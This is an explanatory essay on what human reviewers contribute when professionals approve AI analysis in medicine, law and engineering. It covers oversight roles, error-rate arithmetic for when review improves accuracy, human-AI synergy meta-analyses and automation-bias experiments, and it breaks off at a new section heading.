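# What human overseers contribute to AI-assisted decisions in medicine, law and engineering

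## What a human reviewer of AI analysis is there to add

Human oversight of AI in professional work means that a qualified person examines an AI system's analysis before anyone acts on it. Medicine, law and engineering had a similar arrangement long before AI. Junior staff did much of the reading, drafting and calculating, and a licensed professional checked the result, signed it and took responsibility for it. Professionals increasingly sign work that no person did, and people disagree about what the signature adds.

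A radiologist might open a head scan on which an AI tool has highlighted a suspect region and given a probability of bleeding. She studies the images, agrees, and enters the diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a case like this and lists what can go wrong: a missed bleed, a late diagnosis, or an unnecessary intervention.

Stephen Aarons, a defence attorney in New Mexico, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials while appealing a client's murder conviction. He expected a reliable summary, but the brief he filed contained police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 in September 2026 and held him in contempt for failing to verify the filing, The Straits Times reported in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*.

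A structural engineer might receive beam sizes for an office floor from an AI design program. She might then recalculate a few by hand, find that her results match, and put her seal on the drawings. The seal shows that a licensed engineer takes responsibility for the design.

All three signed work done by an AI system. The radiologist gave the scan a full second reading, and the engineer checked a sample. Aarons checked nothing important, but the court could still punish him for what the brief contained.

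In these cases, AI analysis under supervision means a diagnosis, legal draft, calculation or recommendation that an AI system makes and a human must approve. (The term is unrelated to "supervised learning", which is training models on labelled examples.) The overseer, or reviewer, is the professional who examines the analysis and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect.

### Deciding each case and monitoring many

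Writers on AI often distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", but they use the terms inconsistently. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw a cleaner distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. She is a gate if no output can take effect unless she acts, and a switch if the output takes effect by default and she can only stop or alter it. Someone whose sign-off is mandatory is therefore a gate, even if signing has become routine. Someone who has thirty seconds to object before the machine proceeds is a switch, although the two jobs look much alike from the outside.

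Monitoring can also be slower. A person may read the logs every week and adjust the system, which changes only future decisions. She may also set limits before the system runs and revise them as results come in. Gaube and colleagues assign such work to different people: a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across thousands of scans, and a compliance officer enforces the hospital's legal obligations.

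In a Utah pilot program, the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, from a list of 190 common drugs. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The software then renews prescriptions on its own and refers uncertain cases to a physician. The program now includes several companies, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

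Someone who decides each case can question the patient and learn what the file omits, such as that the patient lives alone. Someone who monitors many cases will miss such details but can notice that a system errs more often for one group of patients, which no single case would reveal. A professional normally has to sign each decision before it takes effect, so most of the claims made for that signature concern deciding individual cases.

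### Four contributions, and responsibility

A human reviewer contributes correctness if the final answer is right more often than the AI's answer alone would be. Catching an occasional error is not enough, because reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. They must fix more errors than they introduce. This contribution can shrink or disappear as the AI improves.

Context consists of facts about the case, or about what the people concerned want, that the professional has and the system was not given. It often leads to a more correct answer, but it deserves a separate name because the correction comes from extra information. A reviewer with the same information as the AI must reason better than it does to correct it, while one who knows a relevant fact it lacks may be able to correct it even if she reasons much less well. She has this advantage only until someone gives the system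 the missing fact.

Communication involves both drawing information out of the people concerned and explaining the result so that they can understand and act on it. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives an example of drawing out information in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes for a prescription renewal mentions a headache or a rash, perhaps without knowing that it matters, and the clinician works out whether the drug caused it.

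Trust is people's willingness to rely on a decision, and it is warranted when the features that produce it also make the decision reliable. A patient who trusts a diagnosis because a specialist spent ten minutes on the scan has a good reason if those ten minutes make errors less likely. If the specialist clicked "approve" without looking, the patient may feel equally confident with no basis.

Responsibility means being the person who must give reasons for a decision and who may be blamed, sanctioned or sued for it. There is a good case for separating it from trust, though some people count it as part of trust, since a client may rely on a lawyer because the lawyer has a licence to lose. In Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware lawyer said he had received a filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The filing contained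 legal authorities that an AI system had invented. Taking responsibility gave the court someone to address but did not make the brief more reliable. Responsibility can support warranted trust if the prospect of blame makes people check more carefully, but whether it does is an empirical question.

### Nine roles for a human in the loop

*Humans in the Loop*, by three law professors (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), gives the most detailed list of reasons for keeping a person involved. It lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play, and divides the corrective role into three kinds. It defines a human "in the loop" as anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, whether or not they do so effectively. The last column below matches each role to the contributions just defined, and is not part of the paper's scheme.

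| Role | Example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective: error | A caseworker cancels a fraud charge that a benefits program raised by mistake | Correctness |
| Corrective: situation | A physician adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusion, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness | Context |
| Corrective: bias | An official verifies a face-recognition match, knowing that the software errs more often on Black women | Correctness, where the bias produces wrong answers |
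| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the plane into a nosedive | Nearest to correctness |
| Justificatory | An official tells a prisoner why the board refused parole | Communication and trust |
| Dignitary | A judge passes sentence even though software might predict reoffending better | None, in its strong form |
| Accountability | A physician keeps the final say over a software recommendation, and the liability with it | Responsibility |
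| Stand-in | An agency adds a sign-off to show that it has done something about the risk | None |
| Friction | A person must approve each trade, which slows high-speed trading | None |
| "Warm body" | A rule keeps drivers in automated trucks to protect their jobs | None |
| Interface | A physician turns a patient's vague account of symptoms into medical terms for the program | Communication |

Some of these matches are loose. Resilience concerns what happens when a system breaks down, and a person may be worth having for that even if she never improves an ordinary answer. Bias correction can also mean rejecting a statistically accurate prediction because it reproduces an injustice, in which case the reviewer is applying a social value rather than making the answer more correct.

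The dignitary role is the hardest to classify. On the strong version, a program that decides something important about a person treats that person as an object, and only a human decision-maker avoids this insult. If that is right, a human adds something even when she is slower, less accurate and silent. On the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, people feel respected because someone hears their circumstances, gives them reasons or lets them contest the result. These are forms of context, communication and responsibility, and a silent reviewer provides none of them.

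Friction and job protection match no contribution, but friction can still be a sensible goal where speed itself does harm. Job protection may be one too, though it serves the reviewer and may leave the patient or client worse off. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals tend to defend their jobs by saying they correct errors. Disguising job protection this way is a problem because a lawmaker who wants fewer errors could demand better software instead.

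### Why a rule must state what the person is for

Many rules require a human reviewer without saying what the reviewer is for. Crootof and colleagues argue that such rules tend to fail, because each role calls for different powers. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who is there to justify a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. If lawmakers only want someone to take the blame, that person only has to be present. When a rule doesn't specify the role, employers can't tell what training, time or authority the reviewer needs, and inspectors have nothing to measure.

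A lawmaker sees a weakness in the software, notes that people lack that weakness, and adds a person, which creates a new system with faults of its own. "Humans in the Loop" calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" and dividing the work accordingly. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system, and found that Boeing had misled the regulator about it. As a result, the training materials left out information that the pilots needed to rescue the aircraft.

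The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act gave human oversight a vague goal, which was to reduce risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Crootof and colleagues read this as a mixture of corrective aims (fixing errors) and dignitary aims (protecting the dignity of the people affected). They ask how anyone would verify that an overseer had protected a right as contested as fairness.

One could object that vagueness is useful here, because a professional signature serves several purposes and legislators who agree on requiring it may not agree on why. Crootof and colleagues accept that roles overlap and ask only that somebody write them down. They suggest that if lawmakers will not choose, the companies that build or field a system should have to state what they expect the human to do. Companies that defend their answer well would face lighter scrutiny, and those that refuse or mislead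 would face penalties.

### Two questions to ask of each contribution

A reviewer's formal position is weak evidence that she contributes what she is meant to. Review is nominal when the person who approves lacks the time, knowledge or authority to change the result. Aarons said that he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate", or invent facts, so he lacked the knowledge to see why checking was necessary. A reviewer may also have the authority to disagree on paper but strong reasons not to use it. Many American states require physicians to consult an algorithm before they prescribe controlled drugs. The company behind it insists that its risk score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, as Crootof and colleagues point out.

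The main alternatives that might supply what a case-by-case reviewer adds are testing before use, audits afterwards, a second system that checks the first, and insurance. Utah is trying several of these at once. State officials waived legal requirements that bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The program relies on the early reviews as a test instead of requiring a doctor to approve every renewal. The state is also considering third-party auditors, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026). Members of the state's medical licensing board urged it to suspend the program.

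Testing can replace a reviewer's check for errors only if the tests resemble the work. Doctronic told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but these were urgent-care cases, and the company reviewed them itself. Agreement with physicians also does not guarantee that a plan is right. Insurance can replace a different part of the reviewer's role by compensating an injured patient. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy that holds its system to a physician's standard. Such a policy does not give the patient an explanation of the decision, and the insurer has no medical licence to lose.

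Replacing a human reviewer with a second AI system can fail, as a New York trademark case shows. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes a defence lawyer who ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, and after later filings contained more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client. The case is stronger evidence against this kind of AI review than against automated checking in general. A program that looked up each citation in a database of decided cases should have found the fourteen, though it would not have shown whether the real cases supported his argument.

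### Questions of fact and questions of what ought to be done

Another way to decide where people are needed is to separate decisions based on fact from those based on judgment, as Schneier (2025) does in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want whichever reader is more accurate. What immigration policy a country should have is a question about values with no single right answer, and he expects people to keep making such decisions. His model for factual tasks is chess, where humans were best at first, then a computer beat the best human, then for a while a human and a computer together beat either alone, and now the best computer wins on its own. On this view, humans improve the accuracy of factual decisions only for a time, and their lasting role is to weigh conflicting values.

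The distinction between factual and value questions is useful, but a single task can involve both. Even the tumour question contains a value judgment, because a test that catches more cancers usually also raises more false alarms, and someone must decide how many false alarms one extra detection is worth. Value questions also do not always need a person at the moment of decision. A building code sets how much load a floor must bear beyond what anyone expects, so the engineer who seals the drawings mostly applies a judgment that others made years earlier.

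A case in NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* involves both facts and values. Two men, both 68, have the same biopsy result, a slow-growing prostate cancer that has not spread. Each can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and changes to sexual function, or have doctors monitor the tumour and treat it later if it grows. How likely the tumour is to spread and how often surgery causes incontinence are factual questions, and an AI system may come to answer them better than any physician. Whether living with an untreated cancer is worse than the side effects depends on the man rather than the tumour, so the two men can reasonably choose differently. The values that matter are the patient's, not the physician's, so the case for a physician here rests on whether she is good at finding out what he cares about and telling him what each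 choice is likely to bring.

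## When human review makes the answer more accurate

A reviewer improves accuracy only if she fixes more errors than she introduces, so her effect depends partly on how many of the AI's answers are wrong.

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer's correction rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong answers that she puts right. Her false-override rate, *s*, is the share of the AI's right answers that she makes wrong. After review, the errors she missed make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and the errors she introduced make up (1 − *e*)*s*. The final error rate is the sum:

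*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

This is lower than *e*, the AI's own error rate, only if

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *s*

A reviewer who fixes half of the AI's wrong answers (*c* = 0.5) and spoils one right answer in twenty (*s* = 0.05) can lower or raise the error rate, depending on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, then in 1,000 cases she fixes 50 errors and adds 45, so the error rate falls from 10% to 9.5%. If a better AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, she fixes 10 errors and adds 49, so the error rate rises from 2% to 5.9%. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with the better AI she has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Her break-even point is an AI error rate of about 9%.

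Proposals to let AI make some medical decisions without a physician rest partly on this arithmetic. It assumes *c* and *s* are fixed, but both may change as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*. A reviewer who knows the system is good may also overrule it less often, which would lower *s*. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer fixes half of those errors, she improves accuracy only if she spoils fewer than about one in a hundred of its right answers.

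### Reviewing only the cases most likely to be wrong

The same reviewer can still help the better AI if she sees only its doubtful cases. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 (2%) wrong. A program flags 1,000 cases as doubtful, of which 150 (15%) are wrong. Reviewing only those, she fixes 75 errors and introduces about 42, which leaves about 168 in total. The overall error rate falls to about 1.7%, whereas reviewing every case would have raised it to 5.9%.

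The gain depends on which cases the program flags. Fifty of the 200 errors lie outside the flagged group, so the reviewer never sees them and cannot correct them. If the program had flagged 1,000 cases at random, their error rate would have been 2%, and her review would have increased the total number of errors.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two ways of reviewing cases in SNAP, the American food-benefit program. In one, staff review only the cases that an AI system flags. In the other, they also give some unflagged cases an ordinary review. If the system flags only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the target by reviewing flagged cases alone and 25 reach it by adding ordinary review, which catches some of the errors the system doesn't flag.

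Under the combined approach, a flagged case gets no review after the caseworker's, so any error the caseworker fails to fix remains. With a lower success rate for these corrections, the approach reaches the target in 24 jurisdictions, slightly fewer than when the simulation lowers the quality of the flags. These results depend on assumed rates, but they suggest that an agency should assign its best reviewers to the flagged cases.

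### When some errors do more harm than others

The condition so far counts every error equally. To weight errors by harm, let *A* be the average harm of the AI errors that the reviewer fixes and *B* the average harm of the errors she introduces. Review then reduces total harm if *e* · *c* · *A* > (1 − *e*) · *s* · *B*. For the reviewer above and an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, *A* must be more than about five times *B*.

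Human review can easily increase the number of errors yet reduce total harm when a few errors are catastrophic. Suppose an AI tool reads 10,000 head scans and makes 200 errors, of which 10 are missed bleeds and 190 are false alarms. Suppose also that a missed bleed does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. A human reviewer corrects half of each kind of error but adds 490 false alarms. Errors nearly triple, from 200 to 590, but total harm, measured in false alarms, falls from 10,190 to 5,585 because the reviewer finds five of the missed bleeds.

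Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that it may be worth keeping people involved in radiology and bail decisions if they reduce the number of rare and very damaging errors, even when AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

The argument also assumes that the reviewer almost never causes a catastrophe herself. Suppose that five of her 490 mistakes, about 1%, are bleeds that the AI found and she dismissed. Ten patients then have missed bleeds, as many as before, and total harm rises to 10,580, which is worse than with no review.

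One remedy is to let her add to the AI's findings but not remove any. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this rule "diagnostic alertness". It counts a case as positive if either the human or the AI reads it as positive. In the example, the rule would stop her from cancelling the AI's false alarms, but also from dismissing a bleed it had caught, and total harm would be about 5,675.

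Review also takes time, which should be weighed against the time lost to errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when a check is worthwhile, using an AI reviewer that checks AI-drafted figures from company accounts. The reviewer's instructions count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The AI reviewer nearly always checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two close to that threshold. Human reviewers may behave quite differently, but the same break-even calculation applies to them.

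### What the experiments found

In studies that test a human and an AI together, augmentation means that the pair does better than the human alone, and synergy means that it does better than either one alone. When the AI is more accurate than the human, human review makes the AI's answers more accurate only if there is synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, each measuring how well the human alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. To compare results from tests with different scales, they expressed each as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower.

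The human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the arrangements, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of this evidence comes from arrangements close to professional review.

One of the experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. For every hundred reviews, participants therefore changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The same researchers also tested people on bird photographs. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

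Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The pooled results fit this idea. Human-AI pairs outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published an update that covers only generative systems. AI agents keep it current by searching for new papers, judging whether they qualify and extracting the numbers. The first release covers 420 papers and shows much the same pattern. Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

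The second figure rests on much less data. The 420 papers contain 1,955 comparisons of the human-AI pair with the human alone, but only 171 of these, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. Most researchers still test whether AI helps people without also testing the reverse. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

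Individual results also differ widely from the averages. More than 90% of the variation between results comes from something other than sampling error, such as differences in the task, the people or the system. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own result will match the pooled figure.

The automated extraction adds another uncertainty. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that AI tools sometimes leave out outcomes or invent numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, from a different company's model family, found no wrong numbers in another 30 papers. These checks are reassuring but small. The agreement with the 2024 result is probably better evidence that the pattern is real, because that result rests on almost entirely different studies.

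Results were better when the human and the AI handled different subtasks than when both answered the whole question. In engineering, for example, a program might size the beams while the engineer decides which loads the building has to bear. The finding is exploratory, and because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, the link between dividing the work and synergy (*p* = 0.031) could easily be chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain was indistinguishable from zero.

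Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such experiments underrate people because they give them little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice. Only 10 of the papers had conditions in which participants were told the right answers afterwards. The estimate for synergy was positive when people got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice (*g* = 0.30, with a margin of error that included zero), but clearly negative when they got explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31).

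No study in the set directly compared reviewers who got feedback with reviewers who didn't, so the difference may have another cause. If it does reflect learning, it matters which professionals find out that they were wrong. A radiologist may see a biopsy result a week later, but an engineer who enlarges a beam that was already strong enough will probably never learn that the change was unnecessary.

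### What the formal results prove

Several papers from 2026 try to prove when synergy is possible. Campagner and colleagues begin with arrangements in which the final answer follows the human and the AI whenever they agree. They prove that synergy then requires the human to be right in more than half of the disagreements where the final answer follows the human, and the AI to be right in more than half of those where it follows the AI.

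The first requirement, which restates the inequality from the start of this section, guarantees that the pair is more accurate than the AI alone. The second guarantees that the pair is more accurate than the human alone. A more general theorem, which includes the same inequality, covers reviewers who sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI both reached. The proofs are fairly routine, and they show which cases a hospital should count but not how many of each it will find.

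Campagner and colleagues apply their conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The rates below are calculated from the paper's published counts.

| Task | Clinicians' error rate alone | AI's error rate alone | Correction rate | False-override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 23.7% | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 22.7% |
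| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 40.7% | 30.0% | 29% | 17% | 33.6% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 21.2% | 22.2% | 86% | 11% | 11.8% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 27.0% | 16.5% | 49% | 16% | 22.1% |
| Small-bowel inflammation on endoscopy | 22.3% | 19.2% | 39% | 10% | 19.7% |
| Ulcerative colitis on endoscopy | 17.4% | 20.0% | 63% | 10% | 15.8% |
| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | 23.1% | 27.1% | 42% | 5% | 19.8% |

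Three of the seven showed synergy: the X-rays, the colitis ratings and the colorectal lesions. The radiologists who read knee MRIs fixed two thirds of the AI's errors, a much larger share than the endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions. But the radiologists made the answers less accurate overall because they also rejected one in five of the AI's right answers, while the endoscopists rejected about one in eighteen. Ranking the two groups only by the share of AI errors they fixed would wrongly put the radiologists first.

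In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that the clinicians lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct advice. In the MRI study, radiologists abandoned a right answer because of the AI's advice 21 times and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 238 times. In each of the other three failures, keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice was also at least five times as common as being misled.

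The seven studies are a limited guide to current practice. Researchers simulated the AI in five of them, and its error rate was never below 16%. Such frequent errors gave reviewers plenty to fix, so the conditions were fairly favourable, but review still failed in four of the seven studies.

A reviewer cannot easily correct errors that she shares with the AI, so several of the proofs concern error correlation, the tendency of two parties to be wrong on the same cases. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) considers any rule that combines two answers according to each party's confidence. Under the paper's model, no such rule can outperform the better party once error correlation exceeds a certain level. When two parties share blind spots, they disagree mostly on cases where both are guessing, so their confidence gives little help in choosing between their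 answers.

In one example, two radiologists are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, combining their answers probably can't help, but it can if the correlation is 0.4. The simple formula behind these figures is strictly valid only for parties who do little better than chance, so it doesn't give a usable correlation threshold for skilled professionals. The proof also doesn't account for discussion, which might lead the two radiologists to an answer that neither had at first.

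Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine when a person can be sure of gaining from AI advice without knowing how good the AI is. She can always gain by giving the advice a small weight if it has at least a known minimum connection with the truth and the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If the errors do tend to go the same way, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a less accurate human.

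One paper compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that their errors went in the same direction. Asking the models to consider what others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. The paper's guarantee is only that people do better with the AI than without it, so even where it holds, a person using the AI may still do worse than the AI alone.

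*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves an "impossibility theorem" for yes-or-no questions where each party gives a probability and the combined estimate always lies between the two. On any single case, the combined estimate can't be closer to the truth than the better of the two. If a doctor says 60% and the AI says 80%, for example, a blend of 70% will be further from the truth than the AI's estimate if the patient has the disease, and further than the doctor's if not. The theorem is less damaging to synergy than it sounds, because it only compares estimates one case at a time.

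But nobody knows in advance which estimate that will be, and a blend can still beat both parties over many cases. Suppose two patients both have the disease. The doctor gives them 90% and 50%, and the AI gives them 50% and 90%. Each party's total squared error, a common measure of accuracy, is 0.26. Averaging their estimates gives 70% for both patients and lowers the total to 0.18. The theorem rules out beating the better party on every case, which is a much higher standard than synergy.

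*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a level of AI precision above which the AI alone does better than a person who uses it. This agrees with the error-rate condition, since a reviewer with fixed habits eventually has too few errors left to correct as the AI improves.

### Whether synergy is the right test

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, think that researchers expect too much of synergy, which they call complementarity. They focus on people, such as patients and judges, who have to decide whether to accept an answer that a professional and an AI produced together. Researchers can measure synergy only once they know the right answers, so a patient can't use it to tell whether today's diagnosis is correct. Synergy is also relative, so a weak student and a weak chatbot may do better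 together than apart and still get most of the problems wrong. A gain in overall accuracy may hide a loss for one group of patients, or take too much time to be worthwhile.

They turn instead to reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. On this account, the patient may accept the diagnosis if the whole arrangement is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes a record of past synergy, tests under realistic conditions, trained staff, and someone who tracks errors and checks what each software update changes.

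Two of their examples show why synergy isn't necessary for reliability. In the first, an AI never makes a mistake, so no doctor working with it can outperform it, but a doctor who always accepts its answer still gives reliable diagnoses. In the second, a forensic examiner uses voice-recognition software to compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. She and the software nearly always agree, and working through each case together improves accuracy only slightly, while the extra documentation delays trials. The lab is reliable because it uses the software only under validated conditions and has colleagues review the work.

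Ferrario and colleagues are right that synergy is a poor guide to whether a patient should accept an answer. But an arrangement can be reliable without the reviewer making it more reliable. If the AI is perfect, for example, its diagnosis deserves belief even though the doctor adds nothing to its accuracy. To find out what the doctor adds, we still have to compare the results with and without her. Ferrario and colleagues come close to accepting this, since they value past synergy as evidence that either party alone would have been less reliable.

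They are right that past averages can mislead, because systems change. A reviewer who made things slightly worse last year might prevent a disaster after a faulty update. The error-rate condition gives a rough estimate of how common such faults would have to be to justify keeping her. The reviewer from the first example adds 3.9 percentage points of error when the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. If an update raises its error rate to 20%, she removes 6 points. She would therefore reduce errors overall only if the AI were faulty more than about 39% of the time. Unless the faulty AI's errors are far more harmful than her own, it would be better to have her check a random sample of cases, which would reveal the fault without giving her the chance to overturn thousands of correct answers.

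## How well professionals catch errors in AI advice

The most direct way to measure reviewers' correction rate is to deliberately give them wrong advice and count how often they reject it. Most researchers who have done this were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence or to miss problems it doesn't flag.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning,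 gives the results.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the correction rate. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, and they also departed from about 18% of the right ones. At those rates, their review would improve on an AI's accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 28% of the time. Sánchez warns against applying the figures to a real clinic, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient's care depended on the answers.

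The table also compares wrong suggestions only with right ones, not with no suggestion, so it can't show how many of the wrong ratings radiologists would have given anyway. Two smaller experiments included unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

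The other experiment, which Sánchez also reviews, tested errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This large drop suggests that readers treat an unmarked image as a sign that there is no cancer, although the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately filled it with AI errors.

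All of these experiments tested people who read medical images, so they are only indirect evidence about lawyers and engineers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that, even within imaging, nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan a patient.

### Wrong advice from an AI and wrong advice from anyone

Physicians now also consult chatbots, which give paragraphs of reasoning with each diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The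 researchers gave half of the physicians the original recommendations and planted serious errors in three of the six given to the other half.

Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing which version a physician had seen. Scores averaged 84.9% when all six recommendations were unchanged and 73.3% when three were altered, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the other three recommendations were the same in both groups, the loss on the altered three was probably about twice the overall gap.

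Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have the same effect. If they are right, the trial shows that physicians use the information they are given, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it. The trial can't test their objection, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give another group the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but attribute them to a senior colleague. If physicians followed the advice more often when they thought it came from ChatGPT, the difference would be automation bias. A group with no recommendations would also help, because the trial's comparison group got good advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

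In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians diagnostic advice about chest X-rays, some of it wrong, and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, which supports the objection.

A Spanish experiment compared physicians' diagnoses with and without AI advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden.

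The physicians would therefore have made most of the errors that looked like deference even without the AI, probably because the same symptoms misled them both. The remaining gap of 17 points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The cases were deliberately hard, which raises the number of shared errors. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

A physician who repeats an AI's mistake has failed to catch it, whether she deferred to the machine, believed a plausible argument or would have made the same mistake unaided. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because telling physicians to be wary of machines won't help with errors they would make on their own.

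### Physicians using an AI that gets worse

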